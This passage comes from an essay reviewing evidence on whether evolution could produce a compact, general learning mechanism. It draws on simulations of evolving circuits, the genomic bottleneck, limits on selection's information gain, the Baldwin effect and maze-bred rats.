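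Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, emphasise that evolution alters how embryos develop and therefore what later mutations do. For example, changing conditions might sometimes favour long legs and sometimes short ones, but always legs that match. Individuals whose development links the lengths of their legs then have an advantage each time conditions change, because a single mutation can lengthen or shorten all the legs. Their descendants can quickly evolve a leg length that no ancestor had. Selection favoured the link only because it had been useful before, but the link also works in new cases because they share a pattern with the old ones. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, suggest that such results might explain how organisms became so good at evolving. In simulations by Parter, Kashtan and Alon, described in *Facilitated Variation*,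 circuits that had evolved under varying goals adapted better to new goals.

Frank extends the comparison with learning by applying a surprising finding about artificial neural networks to evolution. Suppose that a learner has to draw a curve through ten slightly inaccurate measurements. With two parameters, it can draw only a straight line, which misses any bend. With ten, exactly one curve passes through all the points, but that curve predicts new points badly because it swings wildly to fit every measurement error. Statisticians used to conclude that a good learner should have an intermediate number of parameters.

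With a thousand parameters, however, countless curves pass through the ten points, and the usual training methods tend to find smooth ones. As the number of parameters grows, the error on new cases therefore falls, rises to a peak where there are just enough parameters to fit the data exactly, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. This doesn't contradict the Occam bound, because a smooth curve has a short description even if the model that produced it has a thousand parameters.

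In Frank's version, the parameters are the connections and thresholds through which genes switch one another on and off. Past environments serve as the training data and new environments as the test. He offers three reasons why spare parameters might help. Simple solutions occupy more of the space of possible settings, so a search is more likely to hit one. Spare parameters also help to separate real patterns from accidents of a lineage's history. Finally, they spread errors thinly, so an unfamiliar environment is less likely to expose one large weakness.

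Frank predicts that yeast, with its more elaborate gene regulation, should generalise better than bacteria, and that animals and plants should generalise better still. Learners can also show double descent over time, getting worse in the middle of training before they improve again, so he expects old gene circuits to generalise better than recent ones. He reports no new data, and his predictions will be hard to test because a fair comparison would have to use conditions that neither species' ancestors had met. Otherwise it would only measure how many separate solutions each species had stored.

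The analogy also has a gap, because the second descent depends on a training method that tends to find simple solutions. The usual methods calculate which small adjustments to all the parameters would reduce the error, whereas natural selection relies on random mutations. Johnston and colleagues partly address this by citing work showing that untrained networks' preference for simple answers survives training, which arrives at the simple functions about as often as random parameters do. If the same is true of gene circuits, the argument holds, but much of the preference for simple solutions then comes from the bias of mutation towards simple forms.

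### Relations that recur while the details change

Tooby and Cosmides doubt that a general mechanism could evolve at all. A creature that can choose among ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion possible plans, and a mechanism with no built-in knowledge has no way to narrow them down. It also lacks a criterion of success, since success in finding a mate is different from success in finding food. In their view, jacks of all trades achieve generality "only at the price of broad ineptitude". They also hold that selection needs recurring problems and so cannot produce an adaptation to novelty.

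Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept that people could not have evolved purely as general problem-solvers, so they add motives to the account. A hungry child might call a parent, copy someone who is eating or try something that worked yesterday, and the child knows it has succeeded when the hunger goes away. Evolution therefore has to supply only the goal, and any mechanism that reaches it will do, however general.

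This answers the complaint about criteria of success well, but it is a weaker answer to the problem of the ten billion plans. If hunger ends only when the whole plan has worked, it doesn't show a child which partial plans are on the right track, just as a searcher learns nothing from partly correct settings of the twenty switches when only the complete setting brings any benefit. So besides motives, a general learner needs signs of progress or some knowledge of what causes what.

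Chiappe and MacDonald also think that an unstable climate favoured general intelligence. Pollen from the last million years shows that Europe switched repeatedly between moist forest and cold, dry steppe, sometimes within decades. Suppose that forest specialists leave 1.3 offspring each in forest generations and 0.7 in steppe generations, while generalists always leave one. The two averages are equal, but numbers multiply from one generation to the next, so one generation of each kind leaves the specialists with 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 of their original number. After a hundred generations, half of each kind, fewer than one per cent remain. Selection on past success can therefore favour breadth if the past was varied enough. But such a generalist might have one flexible method or just separate routines for forest and steppe.

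Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, agrees with Tooby and Cosmides that nothing can be an adaptation to novelty as such. He points out that Chiappe and MacDonald themselves require an adaptation to have worked "with sufficient frequency", which means that the problem it solves must recur. But he thinks that most new problems are new only in their details. Satoshi Kanazawa, who also regards general intelligence as an adaptation to novelty, gives the example of a fire that lightning starts near a camp, which he says can never recur because lightning never strikes the same place twice. Koenigshofer replies that, by that logic, an apple that fell on Newton in Yorkshire and another that fell on him in London would have nothing in common, and there would have been no law of gravity to discover. Like earlier fires, the new one spreads through dry brush and can be put out with water.

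Koenigshofer divides every problem into details that change and relations that recur. The three recurring relations he names are similarity, causality and covariation (the tendency of one event to go with another). Over many generations the details vary too much for selection to act on them, but the relations are always present. Selection could therefore favour inborn mechanisms for handling each relation, and these mechanisms would also work on problems that no ancestor had met.

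Koenigshofer calls the result a collection of specialisations, which resembles Cosmides and Tooby's view, but his specialisations are much broader. Cosmides and Tooby think that people improvise by combining many narrow circuits, such as those for choosing mates and detecting cheats. Koenigshofer proposes a handful of mechanisms that each apply almost everywhere, which is close to the compact hypothesis.

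There is a convincing case that general mechanisms could have evolved, but it is much less clear that they did. A relation that recurs everywhere makes it possible for selection to produce one general mechanism, but doesn't guarantee it. Causes matter in cooking, toolmaking and friendship, for example, but selection could have produced a separate detector of causes for each, just as it produced separate building routines in bees and beavers under the same gravity.

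### Spare parts and the toolbox

A search that keeps only improvements can get stuck at a design that any single change would make worse, even if a much better one is a few changes away. The biologist Andreas Wagner thinks that redundant parts often prevent this. If many changes don't affect how well an organism functions, a population can drift through very different designs and come across improvements on the way.

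Raman and Wagner tested the idea on simulated electronic circuits in *The evolvability of programmable hardware* (2010). Each circuit had four inputs, four outputs and sixteen logic gates, which combine two on-or-off signals into one by rules such as "on if both are on". Four inputs allow 16 patterns, and a function assigns four on-or-off outputs to each pattern, so there are 2^64 possible functions (about 1.8 × 10^19). There are about 10^45 possible circuits, an average of about 10^26 per function.

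In one study, researchers took circuits that computed 1,000 different functions and altered a gate or a connection at random at each step, keeping only changes that left the function intact. Within 2,000 steps, almost 80 per cent of the circuits differed from their starting designs in all 52 components. As a circuit drifted, a single change could produce functions that no single change to the starting design could. In one case, after only six steps, more than two-thirds of the functions one change away were new. Circuits for two different rare functions were typically only about ten changes apart, whereas two randomly chosen circuits differed in about 44 components.

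Robin Hanson's toolbox account of the mind builds on this work. He notes that bacteria can live on many foods because they make a large stock of enzymes, many of which they don't need at a given moment. He suggests that the human brain is similarly general because it has an extra-large set of mental modules that can connect in many ways, along with some simple methods of searching for useful combinations. Evolution, individual learning and culture would all take part in that search. Skeletons, by contrast, have no spare bones that could take on new roles, and Hanson thinks this is why they change so slowly.

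Raman and Wagner found that four-gate circuits can compute only about four million of the possible functions from four inputs to four outputs, or one in 4.5 trillion. Hanson's favourite illustration, in *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?*, is therefore partly wrong. He writes that four gates are enough to compute all these functions, so the other twelve gates in a sixteen-gate circuit serve only to make evolution easier. Most of the functions can't be computed without the extra gates. But where four gates are enough, Hanson is right that extra gates make evolution easier. Raman and Wagner conclude that circuits of the minimum size would be "utterly unevolvable". They describe a function that both a four-gate circuit and a sixteen-gate circuit can compute, and the larger circuit is much more likely to keep working after random changes.

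Hanson himself raises a more serious problem. Spare parts use resources, so selection should remove any gate, enzyme or brain module that isn't currently useful, however useful it might be later. Wagner answers that parts which look spare in one environment are necessary in another. The gut bacterium *E. coli* could lose more than 70 per cent of its metabolic reactions without growing more slowly on a given food, but it can live on more than 80 sources of carbon. Hanson objects that selection would still remove any part that none of those environments required. If he is right, all the brain's tools must have been useful to our ancestors for something, and any spare capacity for algebra is a side effect.

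Even if spare parts were essential, the mind would not have to be a toolbox. *Evolving Complexity is Hard* (2022) reports similar experiments with circuits that compute only one function each. Again, far more circuits computed simple functions than complex ones, and the number of circuits per function varied by a factor of at least a billion. Yet simulated evolution with 80 gates consistently found circuits for randomly chosen functions of six inputs. In earlier work by Miller and Smith, the circuits that evolved best left more than 95 per cent of their gates inactive. Spare parts helped the search find a single complicated function, so they could equally well have helped evolution find a single learning method.

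The toolbox also needs a way to find useful combinations of its tools within a lifetime, even in subjects that no ancestor studied. A procedure that could do this would itself be a compact method, even if it combined many narrow tools.

A bias towards simple forms, learning by selection and the recurrence of abstract relations all fit a compact core better, while Hanson's account fits an ensemble better. All of these processes could have operated in human ancestors at once, so knowing that selection can produce general solutions doesn't tell us which kind it produced. The answer depends largely on how many ready-made tools a brain inherits, and the size of the genome limits that number.

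## How much information evolution could put into a brain

The human genome is a sequence of about 3.1 billion chemical letters. There are four kinds of letter, so each takes two bits to record. The whole sequence comes to 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes, which is roughly the text of 1,500 books. Everything people inherit through their DNA has to fit into those 775 megabytes, including the instructions for growing a liver and a skeleton.

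A list of the brain's connections would take far more information than the genome can hold. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, and *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) puts the number of connections between them at nearly 10^14. If the connections are listed neuron by neuron, each entry must identify one of 86 billion possible partners, which takes about 36 bits. The whole list then takes about 3.6 × 10^15 bits, or 450 terabytes, which is about 580,000 times the capacity of the genome. A code that ignores the order of each neuron's entries would save about a quarter, but recording the strength of each connection would add to the total.

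Neuroscientists call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't affect every animal. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A table with one bit for every possible connection between them takes about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome could hold some 2,000 such tables. The human genome is only about thirty times longer than the worm's, which is too short to list the connections in a human brain, so it has to contain rules for growing one.

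Rules for wiring neurons can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Other rules use chemical tags on the surface of neurons, which help growing fibres find their targets. With 37 tags, each either present or absent, every neuron in a human brain could have its own label, and doubling the number of neurons would require only one more.

The missing 450 terabytes don't all have to come from experience, because chance also affects how a brain grows. If chance determines which of a thousand similar neighbours a neuron connects to, recording the outcome takes about ten bits, but the brain may work equally well with any of them.

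The genome probably holds much less than 775 megabytes of useful information. According to The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025), about 45 per cent of it consists of transposable elements, sequences that can copy or move themselves around the genome, and well over 90 per cent of these have no function. Less than 15 per cent of the genome shows detectable signs of selection, which would be at most 116 megabytes.

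### How fast a useful variant spreads

Yudkowsky gives two standard formulas for the speed of selection in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007). The first concerns luck. If a new variant has an advantage *s*, the probability that it eventually spreads to the whole population is about 2*s*. To see why, call this probability *p*. The variant disappears only if the line of every offspring that inherits it dies out. If the number of these offspring varies at random around an average of 1 + *s*, then

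1 − *p* = exp(−(1 + *s*)*p*)

and for small *s* the solution is close to 2*s*. A variant with a 3 per cent advantage, which is large for a mutation, therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading.

The second formula gives the time this takes. In a population of *N*, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers has to grow from about 1/*N* to about *N*, a factor of *N*². The ratio grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation, so the variant takes about 2 ln *N* / *s* generations to spread. With a 3 per cent advantage and a population of 100,000, that is about 770 generations, or 19,000 years for humans.

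The wait for the right mutation can be even longer. In a population of a million with one copying error per hundred million letters, a particular mutation arises about once in a hundred generations. If it has a 6 per cent chance of spreading each time it arises, the average wait for one that spreads is about 1,700 generations.

Variants that depend on each other spread even more slowly. Suppose variant B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to individuals who also have variant A. While A is present in 1 per cent of the population, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. B is unlikely to spread until A is common, so Yudkowsky expects a complex adaptation to take millions of years. But unrelated variants can spread at the same time, so total adaptation depends on how many of them selection can favour at once.

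### From one bit a generation to hundreds

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane argued in 1957 that natural selection can replace only a small number of gene variants in a given time. A better variant can replace a worse one only if carriers of the worse one die early or have fewer children. Haldane calculated that these losses typically add up to about 30 times the size of the population, almost regardless of how large the advantage is. If a species can withstand losing a tenth of each generation in this way, one replacement takes about 300 generations. Humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago, or 240,000 generations at 25 years each, which is enough time for only about 800 replacements. The weakness in this argument is that Haldane counted separate deaths for every replacement, but one death can remove many worse variants together.

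Motoo Kimura converted Haldane's cost into bits in 1961, and R. P. Worden published a similar limit in 1995. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains Worden's idea with two parents who have 16 children, of whom two survive. Selecting one in eight provides three bits, the most that the whole species can gain in a generation. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky estimated the limit for mammals at roughly one bit per generation.

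At one bit per generation, human ancestors gained 240,000 bits after the split from chimpanzees. That is 30 kilobytes, or about ten pages of text, and it had to cover the changes to the brain as well as upright walking, nimble hands and every other change to the body.

But this limit doesn't hold in general, and Yudkowsky later added a note that simulations had failed to match it. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* (2024) recounts that the physicist David MacKay had already shown how populations can exceed the limit: they gain information faster when sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents.

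Suppose every individual has one copy of each of 10,000 genes, and each gene has a better and a worse version. At first both versions are equally common, so individuals have 5,000 better versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the top half reproduce, the next generation averages about 5,040. Sex then shuffles the genes into new combinations, which restores most of the variation, so selection can produce another gain of about the same size. In a very large population with free shuffling, nearly everyone has all 10,000 better versions after about 200 generations. This is an average gain of 50 bits per generation, although selecting half of the offspring counts as only one bit in Worden's scheme. Without sex, the variation soon runs out and further gains depend on new mutations, so the gain falls to about one bit per generation.

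Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how differently evolution would have turned out without selection. For instance, if selection determines *n* letters that chance would have left completely random, it has added 2*n* bits. The most it can add in one generation is

*k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is the size of the population, *k* is 1 without sex and 2 if selection acts on both parents, and *C* measures how much reproductive success differs between genotypes. If half of the population has twice the average number of offspring and the other half has none, *C* is one bit.

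This limit is about *N* times as high as Kimura's and Worden's, which assumed that chance plays no part. Suppose selection is so strong that only the single carrier of a new variant can reproduce. The variant takes over immediately, and selection gains log₂ *N* bits at a cost of log₂ *N* bits. Weak selection can gain up to *N* bits for each bit of cost, because even a useless variant has a 1/*N* chance of taking over by luck, and weak selection only tilts the odds in favour of useful ones.

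With an effective population of 10,000, two parents under selection and a *C* of only 0.03, the formula allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could fill a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues consider this "unlikely to have happened", because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. Over the 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, 600 bits per generation would amount to 18 megabytes, 600 times the lowest estimate of 30 kilobytes. The estimates differ mostly because of how weak they assume selection was and how many variants they assume it acted on at once.

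Selection also has to preserve the information it has gained, since mutations keep damaging it. By an older argument, a species with one error per hundred million letters can preserve only about a hundred million letters, or 25 megabytes. Weak selection improves on this limit too. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each of which had a better version that raised fitness by 1 per cent. Individuals ended up with the better version of a given gene only about two-thirds of the time, but together these slight biases held 88 bits of information, and maintaining them took about a thousandth of a bit per generation. Hledík and colleagues suggest that for real species, genome size or some other factor is a tighter limit than mutation.

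### The difference between human and chimpanzee DNA

The number of differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes doesn't show how much information selection added, because most of them probably didn't result from selection. The count also depends on the method. The original chimpanzee genome paper (2005) lined up 2.4 billion letters with their human counterparts and found that 1.23 per cent differed. *MUMmer4* (2018) used more complete sequences, lined up 2.78 billion letters, and found a difference of 1.93 per cent.

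Both figures leave out DNA that doesn't line up between genomes. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) covers chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, two species of orangutan and the siamang, a kind of gibbon. Between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in another species. This range is for all the apes, not humans and chimpanzees in particular. The resulting gaps affected 5 to 15 times as many letters as single-letter changes did.

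According to The Panda's Thumb, the gaps come mostly from repeated sequences and transposable elements. One mutation can insert or delete thousands of letters, so a large percentage difference may reflect few mutations. But *A Pan-pangenome illuminates complex structural variation and selection* (Rocha, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that such large changes were 170 to 260 times as likely as single-letter changes to have a high impact.

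The single-letter changes alone are far too numerous for selection to have favoured each one separately. There are about 30 million in the part of the genome that the 2005 paper compared. If half arose on the human side, that is about 60 per generation since the split. *Complex genetic architecture underlies human hand and foot evolution* (2025) counts about 2.46 million human-specific changes just in regulatory DNA active in developing hands and feet, but notes that many probably had little or no effect. Proteins have changed very little. According to *Apparent differences between human and chimp proteomes are reduced* (2025), 29 per cent of the matched proteins are identical in the two species, and the rest differ by no more than 1 per cent.

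### Rebuilding networks from a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules can specify a circuit that works before it has learned anything. They used two artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. One does a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The other is much smaller and represents the genome. It takes the labels of two units in the task network and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it for every pair builds the whole task network.

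The two networks take turns training. The task network practises on examples. The genome network then learns to reproduce the improved connection strengths, and its imperfect copy becomes the starting point for the next round of practice. After 500 rounds, the researchers tested a task network that came directly from the genome network.

The digit network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, 322 times as many as the 1,973 in the genome network that built it. Without further training, the digit network recognised 94 per cent of new digits. An ordinary network started at 10 per cent, the rate for guessing, and reached about 98 per cent after training. With a genome network of only 613 numbers, the untrained score was still 79 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the genome network had captured more than the general mix of strong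 and weak connections.

In a harder task, sorting colour photographs into ten categories such as cats and airplanes, the genome network was 92 times smaller than the task network. The task network scored 76 per cent without training, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained one. In the video game BeamRider, the untrained task network played almost as well as a trained one, even with a genome network about 3,500 times smaller.

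The results on transfer were mixed. Starting from the digit network slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothes. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that digits are so easy that a network can recognise them without learning anything general about images. Starting from the photograph network cut the time needed to learn house numbers from about 20 passes through the training images to one, which was as good as copying all the original connections. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes with the compressed version, compared with 4.8 with a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

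A simulated cheetah was rewarded mainly for moving forward fast, and ordinary networks often learned to make it tumble on its head or slide on its back. Networks built by a genome network about a fifth their size made it run normally from the start. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, both kinds did badly at first, but the genome-built networks adapted much faster than copies of the ordinary ones, which had to unlearn tumbling and sliding.

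*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the bottleneck is "not a limitation, but a powerful regularization process", meaning that it discourages solutions that depend on accidents of past experience. The cheetah example supports this, but the digit network shows that compression alone doesn't guarantee generality. Compression also gave the photograph network a head start on its own task but didn't otherwise make it learn faster. The paper also describes a later version that did better at high compression, in which the genome network sets probabilities for connections instead of exact strengths.

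These experiments show that short recipes for useful networks exist, but not that a blind search can find them. The training calculated how to adjust every number, and it passed what each task network had learned back to the genome. Animals can't pass what they learn back to their genomes. Human brains would also need far more compression than any of these networks. However, larger networks may be easier to compress by a large factor, because the labels grow so slowly as networks get larger.

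### From a small genome to a compact mind

Byrnes's argument from the genome shows that the brain's specification is short, but only compared with a wiring list. The digit network's genome takes up about 8 kilobytes at 32 bits per number. Even 25 megabytes, the older limit on what selection can preserve, would hold about 3,000 such genomes. The comparison is rough, because the genome also has to build the rest of the body and biological circuits can share parts. Still, a species could probably inherit hundreds of specialised circuits within that limit.

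*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that the bottleneck should produce reusable modules instead of circuits for particular tasks. That may be true of some circuits, but it can't be a general rule. A spider can build a web soon after birth, so its genome must carry the instructions for this particular skill.

The small amount of evolution since the split from chimpanzees is weaker evidence that intelligence is simple than it looks, because 30 kilobytes would measure only the change, not the machinery that changed. For example, two extra rounds of division among the cells that produce neurons would quadruple the number of neurons, and a rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would still work. If a few mutations turned an ape's mind into a human one, the ape's brain must already have been close to what was needed, but it could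 have been extremely complicated.

A growing mind depends on experience of its surroundings as well as on the cell's machinery for reading the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues mention the place cells of rats, neurons that are active when the animal is in a particular location. A map of space appears the first time young pups explore outside the nest, so the tendency to form one is innate, but the places on it come from experience. With only a short genetic rule for making maps, the rat forms a separate map for each environment it explores.

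The estimates of evolutionary speed can't show how many new mental circuits humans evolved after the split from chimpanzees either. If each circuit took as much space as the digit network's genome, the low estimate of 30 kilobytes would hold three circuits and the high estimate of 18 megabytes would hold more than 2,000. But the estimates do support the claim that too little time has passed since farming began for selection to build new mental organs. In the 400 generations since then, selection would have added 50 bytes at one bit per generation, or 30 kilobytes at 600 bits. That total would have covered every trait that helped farmers leave more children, including resistance to disease.

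## Experiments that evolve programs and breed animals

We can't infer what natural selection tends to build from how much information it could add. Researchers have tried to find out by applying selection themselves, to simulated organisms and to rats, fish and flies in the laboratory.

### Learning as a guide for evolution

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated a population of organisms that could learn and gave them the twenty-switch problem, in which an organism benefits only if all twenty switches are set correctly.

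Each organism had 20 genes, one for each possible connection in a small neural network. A 1 put the connection in place, a 0 left it out, and a ? meant that a switch controlled it. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible networks worked. An organism learned by setting its switches at random, up to 1,000 times in its life, and keeping the setting if the network worked. Its offspring inherited its genes, including the question marks, but nothing it had learned.

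According to *How to Shift Bias*, the population had 1,000 organisms. An organism that never found the good network had a fitness of 1, and one born with it had a fitness of 20. One that found it by guessing had a fitness of 1 + 19*n*/1,000, where *n* is the number of guesses it had left. An organism with ten correct genes and ten switches can expect a fitness of about 7.9, and one with twelve correct genes and eight switches can expect about 15.2. A partly correct set of genes now raises fitness because it leaves less to guess. A single wrong gene still keeps fitness at 1, because guessing can't change it.

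At the start, half of the genes were question marks and a quarter were wrong, so only about three organisms in the thousand had no wrong gene. Those few were enough for the average fitness to reach about 11.6 after 50 generations. Without learning, evolution never solved the problem, and the average would have stayed at about 1. Even an organism born with the good network would have made little difference, because mating with almost any other organism breaks up the combination of genes.

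Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. In the simulation, it did not make the whole network inborn. An organism with fifteen correct genes and five switches needs only about 32 guesses, which gives it a fitness of 19.4, so being born with the finished network would add just 3 per cent. Selection therefore left the last few switches for learning to set, since that took few guesses. This is one way evolution might leave a brain flexible, although these organisms could learn only how to reach a single fixed target.

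*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) calls the speedup an illusion and argues that ordinary population genetics can solve the problem without learning. The comparison does favour the learners. A thousand organisms with a thousand guesses each can make a million guesses in a generation, almost as many as there are possible networks, while a thousand non-learners test only a thousand. Hinton and Nowlan would not object to this arithmetic, since their point was that a guess takes far less time and energy than a new organism. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) objects instead that most later studies tracked gene frequencies without calculating how likely learned behaviour is to become inborn, which is the final step in Baldwin's idea.

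Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that the Baldwin effect is of little interest if partial solutions already bring benefits in nature. They also noted that an organism has to recognise the good network when it finds it, and that this ability must evolve beforehand. Tooby and Cosmides think a general learner lacks this criterion of success, which the simulation supplies. Cooperation may help evolution in the same way as learning. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, ran a similar simulation in which cooperation sped up the evolution of a trait that required many genes.

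### Goals that share parts

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms faced a goal that never changed. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tried goals that kept changing but always consisted of the same parts, and found that the evolving circuits developed a separate module for each part. In *Facilitated Variation*, they and Merav Parter then tested whether such circuits could also cope with goals they had never faced.

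The circuits used one kind of logic gate, which is off only when both inputs are on. A typical goal was to switch the output on if inputs *x* and *y* differed or if inputs *w* and *z* differed. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible input patterns that it answered correctly. Some populations kept one goal throughout. Others evolved for 100,000 generations with a goal that changed every 20 generations, for instance to switching the output on if *x* and *y* were the same or if *w* and *z* differed.

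After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could often adapt to a returning goal within one generation, using one or two mutations. Mutations at certain positions in the genome could now switch a whole module from one function to another. Populations that had evolved under a fixed goal needed about twelve times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to adapt to a new one.

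The researchers also mixed equal numbers of both kinds of circuit and let them compete on new goals. When the goal combined familiar parts in a new way, descendants of the circuits with a varied past took over in about 75 per cent of the runs. When one of the parts was also new, they took over in about 70 per cent. When the goal was a randomly chosen function, neither kind had an advantage. Only 520 of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs can be split into a function of *x* and *y*, a function of *w* and *z*, and a rule for combining their results. The circuits with a varied past had become better at goals within that 0.8 per cent but no better at the rest, much as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

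Parter and her colleagues ran the same test on simulated RNA molecules, using folded shapes as the goals. Molecules that had evolved toward varied goals won about 68 per cent of the contests when the new goal recombined familiar parts, but had no clear advantage when it included a new part. When goals changed without sharing parts, evolution usually found no good solution. Circuits occasionally evolved to retain information about two such goals, but this didn't help them adapt to a third.

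The adaptability was also easy to lose. The adaptable circuits had more gates than any one goal required. When the researchers stopped changing the goal and gave smaller circuits a slight advantage, most of the benefit disappeared within a few tens of generations. This supports Hanson's worry that selection removes parts that aren't currently useful. If varied conditions made human ancestors adaptable, the conditions presumably had to stay varied to keep them that way.

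Other groups have had mixed success with changing goals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, obtained modules this way, and Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations. But a later attempt to repeat the neural-network part of the 2005 study found no such modules, though the original's dated methods made an exact copy difficult. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the goals of simulated hosts and parasites also alternated, but modules did not evolve under any settings, even when only half of the traits changed. It is also unclear how often and how fast natural environments change one part at a time.

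### Noise and the cost of connections

Varied goals may not be enough. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated networks of genes that turn an embryo into an adult, which they drew as an insect with or without features such as front wings and a tail. Eight insects formed a family built from the same parts. The population had to match three of them in turn, and they tested whether its genes would then also tend to produce the other five.

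The result depended on how fast the target changed. When it changed every two generations, the population settled on a compromise that matched none of the three insects. When it changed every four million generations, the genes produced only the first insect. At intermediate speeds they produced all three and, much less often, three new members of the family, but no speed produced the whole family.

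With the target changing at a moderate speed, the population at first got better at producing both the insects that had been targets and those that hadn't. Later it kept improving on the past targets but got worse at the others. This is overfitting, in which a learner memorises its examples instead of the pattern behind them. Adding random noise to the targets delayed the problem and helped a little, as did a penalty on strong connections between genes. A fixed penalty for every connection, whether strong or weak, worked far better. The genes then produced all eight insects, though only three had been targets.

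Setting the penalty on connections slightly above the useful range stopped the population from learning anything. The penalty also suited the problem, since the parts of the insects varied independently and a network with few connections tends to make parts vary that way. Kouvaris and colleagues expect the advantage to be greatest in cases like this.

Clune and colleagues had already found that selection for short connections can produce modules even if the goal never changes. Their networks received eight pixels as input and had to report whether certain patterns were present on both the left and the right. Fifty populations evolved for 25,000 generations with selection for correct answers alone, and another fifty were also under weaker selection for short connections. Of the final networks selected for short connections, 56 per cent processed the left and right sides in separate modules,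 compared with none of those selected for correct answers alone. The typical network selected for short connections also made no mistakes, while the typical network without that selection answered 98 per cent of the patterns correctly.

The researchers then changed the question to whether a pattern was present on *either* side. Networks that had evolved with the cost typically adapted in 3 generations, while those that had evolved without it took 65. When the two questions came in the opposite order, the networks took 12 and about 220 generations, respectively.

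This gets around the problem of the snakes, because selection can immediately favour solutions that use less wiring, and here those solutions were also more adaptable. Real nerve fibres take material and energy, and several studies suggest that evolution has kept the total length of wiring in animal brains close to the minimum. However, penalising connections also made networks somewhat more modular on a task that required information from all eight pixels at once. Modules in a brain are therefore weak evidence that its ancestors faced separate problems, since some modules may have evolved just because they saved wiring.

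In all of these simulations of changing goals, the population adapted by mutation, and no individual circuit learned anything during its life. The simulations are evidence about how selection could make a lineage adaptable, which is different from how a person learns algebra. But if selection can find reusable parts for bodies and gene circuits, it could presumably find them for learning mechanisms too.

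### The same picture from two networks

Two networks can do a task equally well but have very different designs. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, show this with pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A small neural network produced each image by computing every pixel's colour from its position. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents. The site then made offspring by randomly altering the networks' connections and sometimes adding units. There was no target, so someone whose egg began to look like a teapot could switch to breeding teapots.

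One of the products was a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout as the one that drew it, but with random connection strengths, and trained it to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the standard training method in AI. The two pictures looked the same, so the researchers examined what each unit in the networks contributed.

The evolved network developed left-right symmetry in its early layers and kept it, reusing the information about one side for the other. Separate units handled the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network assembled the two sides from a patchwork and became symmetrical only in its final layer. When the researchers changed a single connection in the evolved network, the mouth might open or one eye might close, but the picture was still a recognisable skull. Changing single connections in the trained network only distorted the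 picture.

No one could tell from the finished skulls alone which network reused one description and which relied on a patchwork. Nor could anyone tell this about a mind just from its success at many tasks. The skulls suggest that the best way to find out is to look at how a system changes when something alters it.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fixed target, rather than gradient descent itself, caused the disorder. They expect evolution towards a fixed target to produce the same disorder, as it did in the circuits of Parter and her colleagues, so the comparison does not show that evolution in general produces order. The two networks also developed differently, since the evolved one grew from something smaller while the trained one had its full size from the start. Selection was not blind in the usual sense, because human visitors chose the images and may have preferred those whose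 offspring changed in sensible ways. The paper analyses only three images in depth, and each network draws only one picture.

### Rats bred for a maze

Animals have complete brains, so they allow a more direct test. If one capacity underlies many abilities, breeding animals for one ability should improve the others too.

The psychologist Robert Tryon began the most famous attempt in the 1920s at the University of California, Berkeley. He ran rats through a maze with 17 choice points, counted how often they entered blind alleys, and bred the best performers together and the worst together. By about the seventh generation, the error counts of the two lines hardly overlapped, and people came to call the lines "maze-bright" and "maze-dull". Further breeding did not widen the gap much.

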